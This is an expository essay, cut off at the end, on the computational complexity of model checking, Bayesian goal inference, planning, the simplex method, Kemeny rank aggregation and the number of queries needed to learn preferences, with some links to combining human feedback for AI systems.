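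Ignoring constants, checking a system of a million states against a formula of length 10 takes about a billion steps, or one second on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. With a formula of length 40, the same check would take about 35 years. These formulas tend to be short, because people write them and have to understand them.

Here |M| measures the size of the system written out state by state, but engineers rarely write systems out this way. They usually use a program or a circuit, and a system with 60 bits of memory can have 2^60 states, or about 10^18. Even with the shortest possible formula, a linear pass through that many states would take more than 36 years at the same speed. With 300 bits, the system could have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. When the input is the compact description, checking is PSPACE-complete even for one fixed requirement,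 such as "the system never reaches an error state". A tractability theorem can therefore be true but useless for systems that people describe compactly. The same caution applies to the parameterized results on neural networks, because a network is also a compact description of its behaviour on a huge number of inputs.

### Bayesian inverse planning

*Bayesian inverse planning* is a model of how an observer infers goals from actions. The observer assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals, and then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule. Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, writes the rule as

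Pr(goal | action, environment) ∝ Pr(action | goal, environment) · Pr(goal | environment).

Suppose a colleague stands up from her desk, and an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that she wants coffee and a 70% chance that she is going home. People who want coffee walk towards the kitchen 90% of the time, and people who are going home do so 10% of the time. The probability that she wants coffee and walks towards the kitchen is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the probability that she is going home and walks towards the kitchen is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. If she walks towards the kitchen, the probability that she wants coffee rises to 0.27/0.34, or about 79%.

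The model did well in experiments in which people watched a figure move through a maze and guessed which of three marked locations it was heading for. Blokpoel examined the three versions of the model behind those experiments. One gives the figure a single fixed goal, another lets the goal change over time, and the third divides a main goal into subgoals. All three are tractable because the graph of dependencies between variables has treewidth at most 5, however many moves the observer sees. But none can represent several independent goals at once, which people often have.

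Blokpoel's own example is a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble. He searches the kitchen, rejects a sour apple and happily eats a candy bar. She considers two goals, satisfying his hunger (which may be big, medium or little) and eating something sweet (yes or no). Blokpoel gives an illustrative set of probabilities for the six combinations:

| | Wants something sweet | Does not |
|---|---|---|
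| Big hunger | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Medium hunger | 0.05 | 0 |
| Little hunger | 0.60 | 0 |

The best explanation, with probability p = 0.6, is that the boy is a little hungry and wants something sweet. Six combinations are easy to check. But he might also want to see how many bars are left, to bring one back for his mother, and to pretend that he didn't hear her ask him to clean his room. These three yes/no goals raise the number of combinations to 48. In general, k goals with g possible values each give g^k combinations. With 30 goals of three values each, there are about 2 × 10^14, and checking them at a million per second would take six and a half years.

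Blokpoel uses a reduction from SAT to show that inferring multiple goals is NP-hard. The large number of possible combinations alone does not prove this, because a clever method might avoid most of them. In the reduction, each variable in the formula becomes a yes/no goal, and each clause becomes an action that the person always takes if their goals satisfy the clause and never takes otherwise. For the clause "G1 or not G2 or not G3", the person takes the action unless they have goals 2 and 3 but lack goal 1. If the observer sees every action performed, the person's goals must satisfy every clause, so finding the most probable goals solves the formula.

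These hard instances describe very unusual people. A formula with 300 variables becomes a person with 300 simultaneous goals, whose every action depends on an arbitrary logical combination of three of them. A parameterized analysis has to address whether anyone resembles such a person.

### Which restrictions help

*A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013) contains the fullest set of results. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) summarises them using five parameters: the number of actions observed, the number of actions available at each step, the number of goals k, the number of possible values g for each goal, and 1 − p, the distance of the best explanation from certainty.

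| Quantities kept small together | Result |
|---|---|
| Actions observed, actions available, number of goals | Intractable |
| Actions observed, actions available, values per goal | Intractable |
| Number of goals, values per goal | Tractable |
| Distance from certainty, values per goal | Tractable |

Restricting only the number of goals or only the number of values per goal does not make the problem tractable. The number of combinations, g^k for k goals with g values each, helps explain why. Five goals with three values each give 243 combinations, but five goals with 1,000 values each give 10^15. If g can grow with the size of the input, then g^k behaves like n^k, and its exponent grows with the parameter. If both g and k are kept small, g^k depends only on the parameters.

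Blokpoel's thesis had made the stronger claim that a small number of goals is enough regardless of the number of values per goal. The proofs that Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues published in a supplement with the same title assume that every variable has at most some fixed number of values, which explains the stronger claim. The later results treated this maximum as a parameter, and it appeared in every tractable combination of parameters.

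If ETH is true, the running time of any algorithm must grow exponentially with the number of goals, even when each goal has only two values, because the reduction from SAT creates one goal per variable.

The result about certainty depends on what p measures. Blokpoel describes it as the probability of the best explanation after the observations, as in the kitchen example, and suggests that inference is fast when behaviour points unambiguously to one set of goals. But inference can be infeasible even when the behaviour leaves only one possibility. The reduction turns a formula with exactly one solution into a person whose actions leave only one possible set of goals, so p = 1. Finding those goals still means solving the formula, and a fast method for all such formulas would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP.

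The difficulty disappears if p is instead the *joint* probability of the goals and the observed actions. If this is at least 0.01, a search can fix the goals one at a time and abandon any partial combination whose prior probability falls below 0.01. At most 100 mutually exclusive combinations can each have a probability of at least 0.01, so at most 100 survive each step. With 30 goals that can each take three values, the search examines at most 100 × 3 × 30 = 9,000 partial combinations instead of 2 × 10^14.

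However, this condition is much harder to meet, because the joint probability usually shrinks with each observed action. If the correct goals make each action only 70% likely, the joint probability after 100 independent actions is below 10^-15, and the guarantee is useless. Observing someone for longer may therefore weaken the guarantee while also making their goals clearer.

### Why approximation does not remove the hardness

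Even if people need only a good explanation rather than the most probable one, finding it can still be NP-hard. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij made this point in a 2011 letter to a journal, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. They considered *most probable explanation*, the general problem of finding the most likely values for a set of unknown variables given some observations, of which inverse planning is a special case. Computing the exact answer is NP-hard, and so is computing an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose conditional probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

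Blokpoel's reduction shows how this can happen. Any set of goals that violates even one clause has probability zero, because the person would not have taken the corresponding action. A method that found a set of goals whose probability is above zero would therefore have solved the formula.

Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and give good answers. They argue that these algorithms succeed on a restricted set of inputs, and that researchers who rely on them should identify the restriction. For the most probable explanation problem, low treewidth is one such restriction. When treewidth is low, computing the exact answer is also tractable, so the restriction removes the hardness without any need for approximation.

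*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) tests an approximate method of inferring goals against human behaviour. Participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which word the person was trying to spell. The model proposes words related to what the person has built so far, then discards those that would make the earlier moves irrational. It was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of possible words, while using a fraction of the computation. It also predicted people's guesses better than exact inference did, including their mistakes when early blocks were misleading.

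This is good evidence that people consider only a few candidates from a long list. It does not contradict the hardness results, because each participant had to infer only one goal, which had hundreds of possible values. A computer can easily check hundreds of words one by one, and the exponential growth appears only when several goals combine. The participants' mistakes also fit the letter's argument, since a shortcut that relies on early cues being informative does badly on inputs where they mislead.

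### Restrictions that work only in combination

Inverse planning also requires computation that the theorems about goal inference don't count. The theorems take Pr(action | goal, environment) as part of the input, but calculating those probabilities requires working out what a rational person would do to reach a goal, which is itself a planning problem. Planning is PSPACE-complete in general, and it is hard for the same reason that model checking is hard when systems are described compactly.

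Parameterized results distinguish kinds of planning that classical theorems group together. Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues take plan length as the parameter and limit the number of preconditions and effects per action. If actions have no preconditions and one effect each, planning is in P. With two or three effects and still no preconditions, it is NP-complete, but the two-effect case is fixed-parameter tractable while the three-effect case is W[1]-complete.

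Bäckström, Chen and colleagues found a similar separation for planning problems in which at most one action can set a given variable to a given value. These problems are still NP-hard, but they are fixed-parameter tractable in the plan length, and a well-known planning program needs only a small modification to take advantage of this. They suggest that many successful uses of planning may be "almost tractable" cases that existing programs exploit by accident. This hypothesis is reasonable, but SAT is a reason not to accept it without measurements.

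de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, studied how restrictions combine. In their problem, a planner has a stored plan for an earlier task and must add steps at the beginning and end to solve a new one. Under classical analysis, reusing a plan is in general no easier than making one, because in the worst case the old plan is irrelevant. The researchers instead asked what happens when the changes are small in various ways:

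| What is small | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|
| Number of different actions available for the added steps | Yes |
| Number of variables and number of values those actions mention | Yes |
| Number of variables only | Probably not |
| Number of values only | Probably not |
| Number of added steps | Probably not |
| Number of added steps and number of variables | Probably not |
| Number of added steps and number of values | Probably not |

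The number of added steps seems the most natural measure of how much a plan has changed, but bounding it doesn't help, even in combination with one of the other two quantities. Bounding the variables and values together does help, because it limits the number of possible actions, which is enough for tractability. Suppose the added actions can mention only three variables with four values each. A precondition either ignores a variable or requires one of its four values, so there are 5^3 = 125 possible preconditions. There are also 125 possible effects, so there are at most 15,625 different actions, however large the rest of the problem is. If either the number of variables or the number of values can grow without limit, so can the number of actions.

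The same pattern holds for inferring goals, where the two quantities are the number of goals and the number of values per goal. In both cases, showing that one plausible quantity is small in practice would not be enough to explain how the problem could be tractable.

### When a parameter explains something

A proof that a problem is fixed-parameter tractable explains why real instances are easy only if four more conditions hold. The parameter must be measurable on an actual instance and, as Roughgarden requires, small in the instances that matter. The function f must not be astronomically large at those values, since the definition permits 2^(2^k), which has 309 digits at k = 10. And researchers must not have chosen the parameter after the fact, by trying many features on the easy instances and keeping one that fit.

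The length of an LTL formula does well on all four conditions. Anyone can count the symbols, engineers have their own reasons to keep formulas short, those reasons are unrelated to how fast the checker runs, and checking a short formula takes a modest amount of computation. Strong backdoors in SAT formulas fail the first condition, because Zulkoski and colleagues could not compute useful bounds on their size.

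For human goals, the function f is a smaller problem than counting the goals. Five goals with ten values each give only 100,000 combinations. But nobody can count a person's goals the way they count the symbols in a formula, and the count depends on how finely one divides them. "Have a healthy snack" could be one goal with many values or several goals with two values each.

There is little evidence that the parameters are small. Blokpoel considers it plausible that people pursue few goals at once, perhaps because they would otherwise struggle to plan their actions, but offers no measurements. Zeppi and Blokpoel looked for social causes, drawing on the "mindshaping" hypothesis that culture makes people easier to understand by making them more alike. Habit and ritual might limit how many goals people pursue at once, and teaching and norms might make behaviour less ambiguous. But Zeppi and Blokpoel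 found no known process that would keep the number of values per goal small, and every tractable combination requires that number to be small. Even if everyone had the same possible intentions, there could be an enormous number of them.

They suggest that some mental process may select the relevant intentions from the list, but deciding what is relevant is itself a notoriously hard problem. The block-stacking experiment supports one candidate for such a process, but there the letters already on the stack narrow down the possible words. An observer trying to infer someone's career plans or moral values may have no cues as informative.

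Reichman, Lieder and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing a structural parameter on people. They predicted that people would choose means of achieving goals more successfully when the connections between goals and means were more tree-like. They also predicted a U-shaped relationship between performance and the average number of goals that each means serves. They report that six behavioural experiments confirmed their predictions. This supports the idea that parameters from algorithm design can predict what people find difficult. But the participants were choosing means to achieve goals, not inferring someone else's goals, and the experiments do not establish that goals in everyday life have a tree-like structure.

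Blokpoel's theorem concerns the goals an observer is willing to consider, which may differ from the goals a person has. If an AI system assumes that its user has at most three goals, it can search the combinations quickly, even if the user has ten. A small parameter therefore guarantees a fast answer within the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model fits the user. Checking the fit requires evidence, and the number of queries needed to gather it is a separate question.

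The risk of choosing a parameter after the fact is serious here, because the research began with the observation that people infer goals quickly. Blokpoel reasons that if inverse planning is the right model, some restriction must make everyday cases tractable. The speed of human inference is therefore not independent evidence that the restriction holds. To address this, Blokpoel made a testable prediction that people should become slow or inaccurate when the person they are watching has many goals and the best explanation is also improbable, but should cope when only one of these is true. The thesis left this experiment to others. If people coped with both at once, Blokpoel writes, either inverse planning is the wrong account of how they infer goals, or some restriction that nobody has considered makes the problem easy.

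## Smoothed analysis and combining many people's rankings

Parameterized analysis looks for structure that makes an instance easy, while smoothed analysis relies on noise. The best-known success of smoothed analysis is the simplex method for linear programming. A linear program with d variables and n constraints might maximise the profit from d products when labour and materials are limited. The points that satisfy every constraint form a solid with flat faces. If the solid has corners and there is a best point, at least one corner is a best point.

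The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner where the quantity is larger. It stops when no neighbour is better. Each move is a *pivot step*, and a *pivot rule* chooses the edge when several would increase the quantity. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, report that in practice the number of steps grows roughly linearly with the dimensions of the problem, and that nobody has fully explained why.

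### The Klee–Minty examples

Klee and Minty's hard examples are cubes with tilted sides. The two-variable version asks for the largest x₂ subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁/4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/4. Its four corners have heights 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1. One edge connects the lowest corner to the highest, but a three-step route also climbs there through the other two corners. Adding a third variable, constrained to lie between x₂/4 and 1 − x₂/4, doubles the number of corners to eight, and again one route visits them all, climbing at every step.

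With 50 variables, such a route has 2^50 − 1 steps, which would take about 36 years at a million steps per second. A standard pivot rule can follow this route, and other researchers have since built similar bad cases for almost every major rule.

### Why noise destroys them

Spielman and Teng studied the *shadow vertex* rule. The solid's shadow on a flat surface is a polygon, and the rule follows the corners of the solid that appear on the polygon's boundary. The number of steps is at most the number of corners in the shadow, so a run can be slow only if the shadow has an enormous number of corners.

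The turns at the corners of any convex polygon add up to 360 degrees, so if a polygon has a billion corners, the average turn is less than a millionth of a degree. Such a shape exists only if the constraints are arranged with extreme precision, and slight random changes to them usually remove most of the corners. This is only a rough picture of the proof, which has to bound the expected number of corners.

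Spielman and Teng's original bound for the simplex method was about σ^-30·d^55·n^86 steps for d variables and n constraints, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise after scaling each constraint so that its coefficients have length at most 1. With 100 variables, 200 constraints and σ = 0.0001, this comes to about 10^428 steps. The bound is polynomial, but it is too large to explain why the method runs quickly in practice.

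Two decades of improvements have brought it down to the bound that Bach and Huiberts proved, which is

σ^(-1/2)·d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4),

up to a constant factor. The same example now gives about 600 million steps. That is a vast improvement, although real solvers would probably need only a few hundred. Bach and Huiberts also constructed programs, with exponentially many constraints, in which even the shortest route between some pairs of corners grows like σ^(-1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. No pivot rule can therefore depend much less on the noise than theirs does.

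### Whether real linear programs are noisy

The theorems hold whether or not real data contains this kind of noise, but they explain the speed of real solvers only if it does. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) argue that it doesn't. This is some of the strongest criticism, and two of the paper's four authors, Huiberts and Bach, also proved the best bounds.

Their first objection is that Gaussian noise makes every coefficient non-zero, whereas fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients in most real linear programs are non-zero, because each constraint involves only a few variables. The theorems therefore describe programs that look nothing like real ones. Spielman and Teng recognised this weakness and suggested adding noise only to the non-zero coefficients. But Bland's rule, which picks the eligible variable with the lowest index, can still take exponentially many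 steps with such noise. It does so on the Klee–Minty cubes for any tilts between 0 and 1/2, even unequal ones. If every tilt starts at 1/4, small random changes to the non-zero coefficients still leave the number of steps exponential.

The second objection is that smoothed analysis gives better guarantees when there is more noise, but software manuals tell users to enter coefficients as precisely as possible, because rounding can slow a solver down.

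Bach and colleagues also question whether errors in different coefficients are independent. A constraint in PILOT4, a standard test problem, has coefficients such as −15.79081 and 717.562256, which look like measurements. When researchers randomly changed each coefficient by as little as 0.1%, the original solution missed the constraint's required value by 150% on average. The coefficients probably depend on one another in ways that independent noise destroys.

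Bach and colleagues propose *by-the-book analysis*, in which researchers study real software and inputs, choose assumptions to match, and only then try to prove a bound. This order guards against the same risk as choosing a parameter after the fact. For the simplex method, they read textbooks, manuals and source code and interviewed developers. They then proved that a version of the method runs in expected polynomial time if users scale their inputs suitably and the solver perturbs the constraint bounds and tolerates tiny violations. The randomness comes from the solver, so the proof does not have to assume noisy data.

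### Kemeny ranking

Smoothed analysis is harder to apply to rankings because, like logical formulas, they contain no numbers to which small amounts of noise can be added. Rankings matter to alignment because an AI system that serves many people needs some way to combine their preferences.

Developers of language models commonly show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They pool these judgments by training a *reward model*, a network that scores responses, so that preferred responses tend to score higher. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Reward model training gradually adjusts the scores to fit the comparisons and does not compute the exact ranking discussed below. A proof that the exact ranking is hard to find therefore does not show that existing preference training is slow.

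*Kemeny ranking* is a more demanding way to combine preferences. The *Kendall distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they put in opposite orders. A Kemeny ranking is one with the smallest total distance to all the voters' rankings.

Suppose nine people rank three responses. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. These majorities form a cycle, so every ranking contradicts at least one of them. The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts only the narrowest majority. Its total disagreement is 3 + 2 + 5 = 10, and the next best ranking, B, C, A, has 12.

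With three candidates, it is easy to find the narrowest majority and overrule it. With hundreds, there may be a huge number of overlapping cycles, and overruling one majority can break several at once. Choosing which majorities to overrule so that their margins add up to as little as possible is a version of the *feedback arc set* problem, which asks how few arrows must be deleted from a diagram to leave no cycles.

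*Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) gives a statistical reason to want a Kemeny ranking. If there is one correct order, and each voter reports it with random errors that swap pairs with some probability below one half, a Kemeny ranking is the most likely correct order. This justification suits search engines that estimate the relevance of the same pages. It is weaker for moral or political questions, where people may disagree because their values differ rather than because some of them made errors.

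### Counting voters and counting candidates

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. Dwork and colleagues then showed that it is NP-hard even with four voters, and *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) notes that the result holds for every larger even number of voters. A preprint from July 2026, *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, claims hardness for three. The problem is easy with two voters, because either voter's ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

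The number of voters is thus useless as a parameter, because an FPT algorithm would solve every four-voter instance in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. But the hard four-voter instances must have many candidates, and the number of candidates m is a much better parameter.

The obvious method checks all m! rankings. A better one builds a table of the best ranking for each set of candidates. To fill in an entry, the algorithm tries each candidate c in first place, followed by the best ranking of the rest, which is already in the table. It keeps the ranking that disagrees least with the voters. The disagreement added by putting c first depends only on how many voters prefer each of the others to c. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) gives the running time as about 2^m·m²·n, where n is now the number of voters.

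With 100 voters and a billion steps per second, the difference between 10 and 40 candidates is as follows:

| | 10 candidates | 40 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rankings | 3,628,800 | 8 × 10^47 |
| Sets in the table | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| Running time | 0.01 seconds | about 5.6 years |

NP-hardness doesn't matter when a company combines its users' rankings of ten draft rules. It could matter if the company wanted a ranking of every response its model might give.

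An instance with 40 candidates may still break into smaller ones. Suppose a majority of voters prefers each candidate in some group to each candidate outside it. Dwork and colleagues point out that a Kemeny ranking then puts the whole group above everyone else. An algorithm can therefore rank the two parts separately. If the 40 candidates split into four such tiers of ten, the algorithm needs four tables of 1,024 entries each instead of one table with about a trillion.

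### When voters mostly agree

Betzler and co-workers found an algorithm whose running time has an exponential factor of 16^d, where d is the average Kendall distance between two voters' rankings, rounded up. When voters mostly agree, each candidate's place in a Kemeny ranking must be close to its average place in the voters' rankings. Only about 4d candidates can then occupy any one position, and there are 2^(4d) = 16^d subsets of those candidates to consider.

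With forty candidates, and ignoring polynomial factors, this algorithm is faster than the previous method only when voters agree on almost 99% of pairs. Forty candidates form 780 pairs. If two voters disagree on three of these pairs on average, 16^d is 4,096. If they disagree on ten, it is 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^12, the same as for the previous method. Voters who ranked the candidates at random would disagree on about 390 pairs.

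Other measures of agreement work too. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2010) cites an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the largest difference between the places that any two voters give the same candidate. One eccentric voter can make that number large, whereas an average is less sensitive to outliers.

### Settling for a nearly optimal ranking

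Approximation helps more here than it did with inferring goals. Dwork and colleagues used the *footrule distance*, which adds up how many places each candidate moves between two rankings. It is always between one and two times the Kendall distance. A polynomial-time matching algorithm can find a ranking that minimises the total footrule distance, and that ranking's total Kendall distance is at most twice the smallest possible.

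Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's *How to Rank with Few Errors* gives a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*. For any fixed margin, such as 1%, the scheme has a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a ranking within that margin of the smallest total disagreement. These algorithms are too slow to be useful in practice.

A ranking with close to the minimum total disagreement can still be very different from the Kemeny ranking. In the nine-voter example, B, C, A is within 20% of the minimum, but it puts the Kemeny winner, A, last. A near-minimum ranking is acceptable if the aim is to limit total disagreement, but it may be a poor guide to which response the exact method would have chosen.

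### Noisy voters

*The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (Xia and Zheng, 2020) contains the first smoothed results for this problem. In its set-up, an adversary chooses a probability distribution for each voter, and the voter's ranking is drawn at random from it. The main example is the *Mallows model*, which has a central ranking and a number φ between 0 and 1. Each additional pair of alternatives that a ranking orders differently from the central one multiplies that ranking's probability by φ. At φ = 0.1, each extra disagreement makes a ranking ten times less likely, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely.

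They proved that for any range of Mallows noise that includes some value below 1, no algorithm has polynomial smoothed running time unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which complexity theorists widely doubt.

Noise fails to help because it averages out over many voters. Suppose the adversary arranges for 50.5% of voters, on average, to prefer A to B after the noise. Among a million voters, the expected margin is 10,000 votes and the typical fluctuation is about 1,000, so the majority almost certainly survives. Among 100 voters, the expected margin is one vote and the typical fluctuation is about ten. With enough voters, the adversary can therefore encode a hard feedback arc set problem in the majorities, and a Kemeny ranking of the noisy votes still solves it. In a linear program, by contrast, each coefficient receives noise only once, so the noise doesn't average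 out.

Xia and Zheng's proof needs about m^11 voters for m candidates under the Mallows model. With 40 candidates, that is 4 × 10^17 voters, or about 50 million times the number of people alive. The proof is valid because m^11 is polynomial in m, and a different proof might need fewer voters. But this proof gives little reason to expect hard instances from a few thousand people with noisy opinions. The NP-hardness result for four voters covers small groups, but it assumes no noise.

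Xia and Zheng also proved that if the central rankings are close together and φ is small, the voters' average distance is probably small, so the 16^d algorithm is fast. Suppose all voters share a central ranking of 40 candidates. The bound on the expected average distance is below 1 when φ = 0.01, but it is about 10 when φ = 0.1, and at that distance 16^d is about a trillion. More noise weakens this guarantee because it makes the voters' rankings differ more, whereas the guarantee for the simplex method improves with noise.

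Whether an algorithm counts as efficient also depends on the definition of smoothed complexity. Bläser and Manthey's alternative definition allows an algorithm more time when the noise is slight compared with the number of possible inputs. Xia and Zheng proved that, by this definition, checking all m! rankings of m candidates is efficient under the Mallows model once m is large enough. With φ = 0.5, 33 candidates suffice, although there are almost 10^37 possible rankings. Xia and Zheng concluded that the definition is unsuitable for voting.

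### Voting rules that noise makes easier

*Beyond the Worst Case* (Xia and Zheng, 2022) compares Kemeny's rule with Dodgson's rule and Young's rule. All three are NP-hard in the worst case. Dodgson's and Young's rules both start from the *Condorcet winner*, a candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. Since there may not be one, Dodgson's rule picks the candidate who could become one with the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates in voters' rankings. Young's rule picks the candidate who is the Condorcet winner among the largest subset of the voters.

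In one model, each voter follows the adversary's instructions with probability 1/m, where m is the number of candidates, and otherwise submits a completely random ranking. With 40 candidates, the adversary controls about one vote in 40. Computing the Kemeny ranking is still hard in this model, under an assumption similar to the earlier one. Dodgson's rule becomes easy to compute when there are enough voters.

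The reason is that a candidate A who is behind B needs a certain number of extra votes against B. The easiest way to gain one is to find a voter who ranks B immediately above A and swap the two candidates. In nearly random rankings of m candidates, about one voter in m ranks them this way, which is usually more voters than A needs. A simple algorithm can then count A's shortfall against each rival separately and add up the results. Xia and Zheng's formula guarantees a 99% chance of success with about 54,000 voters for 10 candidates, or about a million for 40. Their hardness proof for Kemeny needs about m^15 voters in this model, so the contrast between the two rules applies to very large electorates.

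Dodgson's rule is still hard under some kinds of noise. In another model, people are sure of their top few choices and order the rest at random, which is plausible for someone rating films or products. The adversary can then put a hard instance among the top choices, where noise rarely disturbs it, and fill the lower places with irrelevant candidates. Dodgson's, Young's and Kemeny's rules all remain hard in this model.

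The complexity of Kemeny's rule is still open in the pure average case, where every voter submits a random ranking. Xia and Zheng conjecture that Kemeny's rule remains hard to compute there, while Young's rule becomes easy with high probability.

### Experiments on real rankings

*Experiments with Kemeny Ranking* (Ali and Meila, 2011) tested 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms on 49 data sets. The real data consisted of 16 rankings of 59 skiers and the results of 37 web searches on four search engines. Each search produced about 315 pages to rank, so these instances, like the NP-hard ones, had four voters and many candidates. The table method would have needed about 2^315 entries.

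A commercial solver for integer programs nevertheless found an optimal ranking every time. An *integer program* is a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers, and here each variable records whether one candidate goes above another. Ali and Meila also solved the problem without the whole-number requirement, which is supposedly what makes it hard. The optimal value was the same with and without the requirement in all 37 web searches.

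About two-thirds of each ranking in the web data was random, because each engine supplied only its top 100 pages and the researchers then added, in random order, the pages that only other engines had found. The solver also handled purely random data with 100 voters and 100 candidates, so the exact problem can be manageable at this size even without much agreement among voters. On the web searches, its running time grew roughly exponentially with the number of pages, as the theory suggests it would.

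Fast methods came close to the minimum total disagreement. The *Borda* method, which orders candidates by their average place, was never more than 2.5% above it. *Local search* moves one candidate at a time until no single move reduces the disagreement. On the web searches, it was within 0.05% of the minimum on average and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the exact solver.

Ali and Meila divide instances by strength of consensus. When consensus is strong, the Borda method usually finds the Kemeny ranking. When it is weak, a slower algorithm can noticeably improve on Borda. They describe instances with no consensus as truly hard, but say that a Kemeny ranking means little there because one extra voter may change it completely.

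Their data only partly supports this link between hardness and disagreement. The total disagreement of the Borda ranking predicted the exact solver's running time with an R² of 0.95 on a logarithmic scale. But total disagreement also grows with the number of candidates, so the prediction may largely reflect size. When they adjusted the optimal disagreement for size, neither it nor running time predicted the other. A lack of consensus also doesn't always make the computation difficult. If half the voters submit one ranking and the other half submit its reverse, every possible ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

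When the rankings express values, instances that lack consensus still matter. A group that agrees about everything hardly needs a method for combining preferences, so the choice of method matters on contested questions. Ali and Meila suggest looking for blocs of voters who agree among themselves, which would at least show that a single ranking hides a division.

Later researchers shrank real instances before solving them, using rules that never change the optimum. They found exact Kemeny rankings within milliseconds for web-search and sports data with more than 100 candidates. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) develops stronger rules and uses only whole-number arithmetic so that rounding errors cannot invalidate them.

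### How the verdict depends on the tool

| Method of analysis | Verdict on exact Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|
| Worst case | NP-hard, even with four voters |
| Few candidates | Easy for 10, very slow for 40 with the table method |
| Voters close together | Easy if they agree on nearly every pair |
| Approximation | Polynomial time for any fixed margin |
| Smoothed analysis | Hard, in proofs with enormous numbers of voters |
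| Random rankings | Open, with a conjecture that it is hard |
| Experiments | Solved exactly on every data set that Ali and Meila tried |

These results are compatible because they cover different sets of instances. The web searches belong to a family that is NP-hard in the worst case, and they have far too many candidates for the table method, yet a solver found exact rankings for them. None of the theorems in the table predicts this. The experiments do not guarantee that the next data set will be easy, particularly if it has thousands of candidates and deeply divided voters.

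## How many questions it takes to learn a preference

Methods for combining rankings assume that people have already supplied them. A faster computer cannot shorten the time this takes people, because the missing information is in their heads. A lower bound on the number of queries can therefore change only if we change the assumptions about which preferences a person could have, how likely each possibility is, or what the learner may ask.

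### Sorting by comparison

The counting argument that gave a minimum of 22 questions for ten options works for any number of options. If a learner can ask only which of two options a person prefers, it needs at least log₂(n!) questions to rank n options in the worst case. This minimum grows like n·log₂ n, and for 1,000 options it is 8,530.

A simple method comes close to this. The learner keeps a sorted list and compares each new option with the one in the middle, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on. For 1,000 options this takes at most 8,977 questions, whereas asking about every pair would take 499,500. At ten seconds per question, 8,530 questions take almost 24 hours. A million options would take nearly six years.

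A problem can be NP-hard even if its hard instances are rare. In learning a preference ranking, hard instances are typical if all rankings are equally likely. With 8,000 questions about 1,000 options, a learner can identify at most 2^8000 of the roughly 2^8529 rankings, or fewer than one in 10^159. The average case then takes almost as many questions as the worst case, and the hard instances are the rankings without a pattern that the learner could have guessed.

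Real preferences have patterns, which can reduce the number of questions needed. If everyone had one of 1,024 known rankings, the counting argument would give a lower bound of only ten yes/no questions. In general, the average number of questions is at least the *entropy* of the distribution over rankings, a parameter that measures in bits how unpredictable a ranking is.

Asking the person to pick the best of 16 options, rather than the better of two, also reduces the number of questions. Each answer carries up to four bits instead of one, which lowers the minimum for ranking 1,000 options from 8,530 questions to 2,133. A learner that needs only the person's favourite can find it with 999 two-way comparisons.

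### Preferences that depend on a few features

The minimum falls much further if the person values each option by a weighted sum of d known features, such as price, speed and safety. The learner then needs to find only d weights. Each comparison between two options divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary. With 1,000 options and ten features, the 499,500 possible boundaries divide that space into at most about 2^153 regions, one for each possible ranking. The minimum from the counting argument therefore drops from 8,530 questions to about 153.

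Some sets of options still need many more comparisons. Even with three features, 1,000 options can be arranged so that a learner needs 999 comparisons just to confirm a ranking. In this arrangement, a slight change of weights can swap any two neighbours in the ranking without changing any other comparison, so the learner has to ask about every neighbouring pair.

Numerical answers avoid this problem. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) points out that if an agent's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, a learner can find all the weights from k exact reward values, taken from suitably different situations, by solving k linear equations. With ten features, ten numbers would determine the ranking of 1,000 options or of a million. This is realistic for an artificial agent that can report its reward function. But few people could say exactly how much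 they value something, and a learner needs more numbers when they are noisy.

Brown and colleagues argue that a weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks, because the features can be arbitrarily complex and even come from a neural network. But complex features are harder to find, and a network may supply thousands of them. The theorem is stated for a given number of features, and how many lie behind a real person's preferences is an empirical question.

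### Feedback that misleads in some contexts

The counts so far apply when people answer correctly. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a single-author preprint, considers feedback that is unreliable in some contexts.

Suppose raters compare answers to medical questions, and 1% of the questions are about doses. In one possible world, the right answer to a dose question is the cautious one, and in another it is the detailed one. The worlds are otherwise identical, so only the dose questions can distinguish them. The raters are unsure about doses, so they choose the cautious answer 60% of the time in the first world and 40% of the time in the second.

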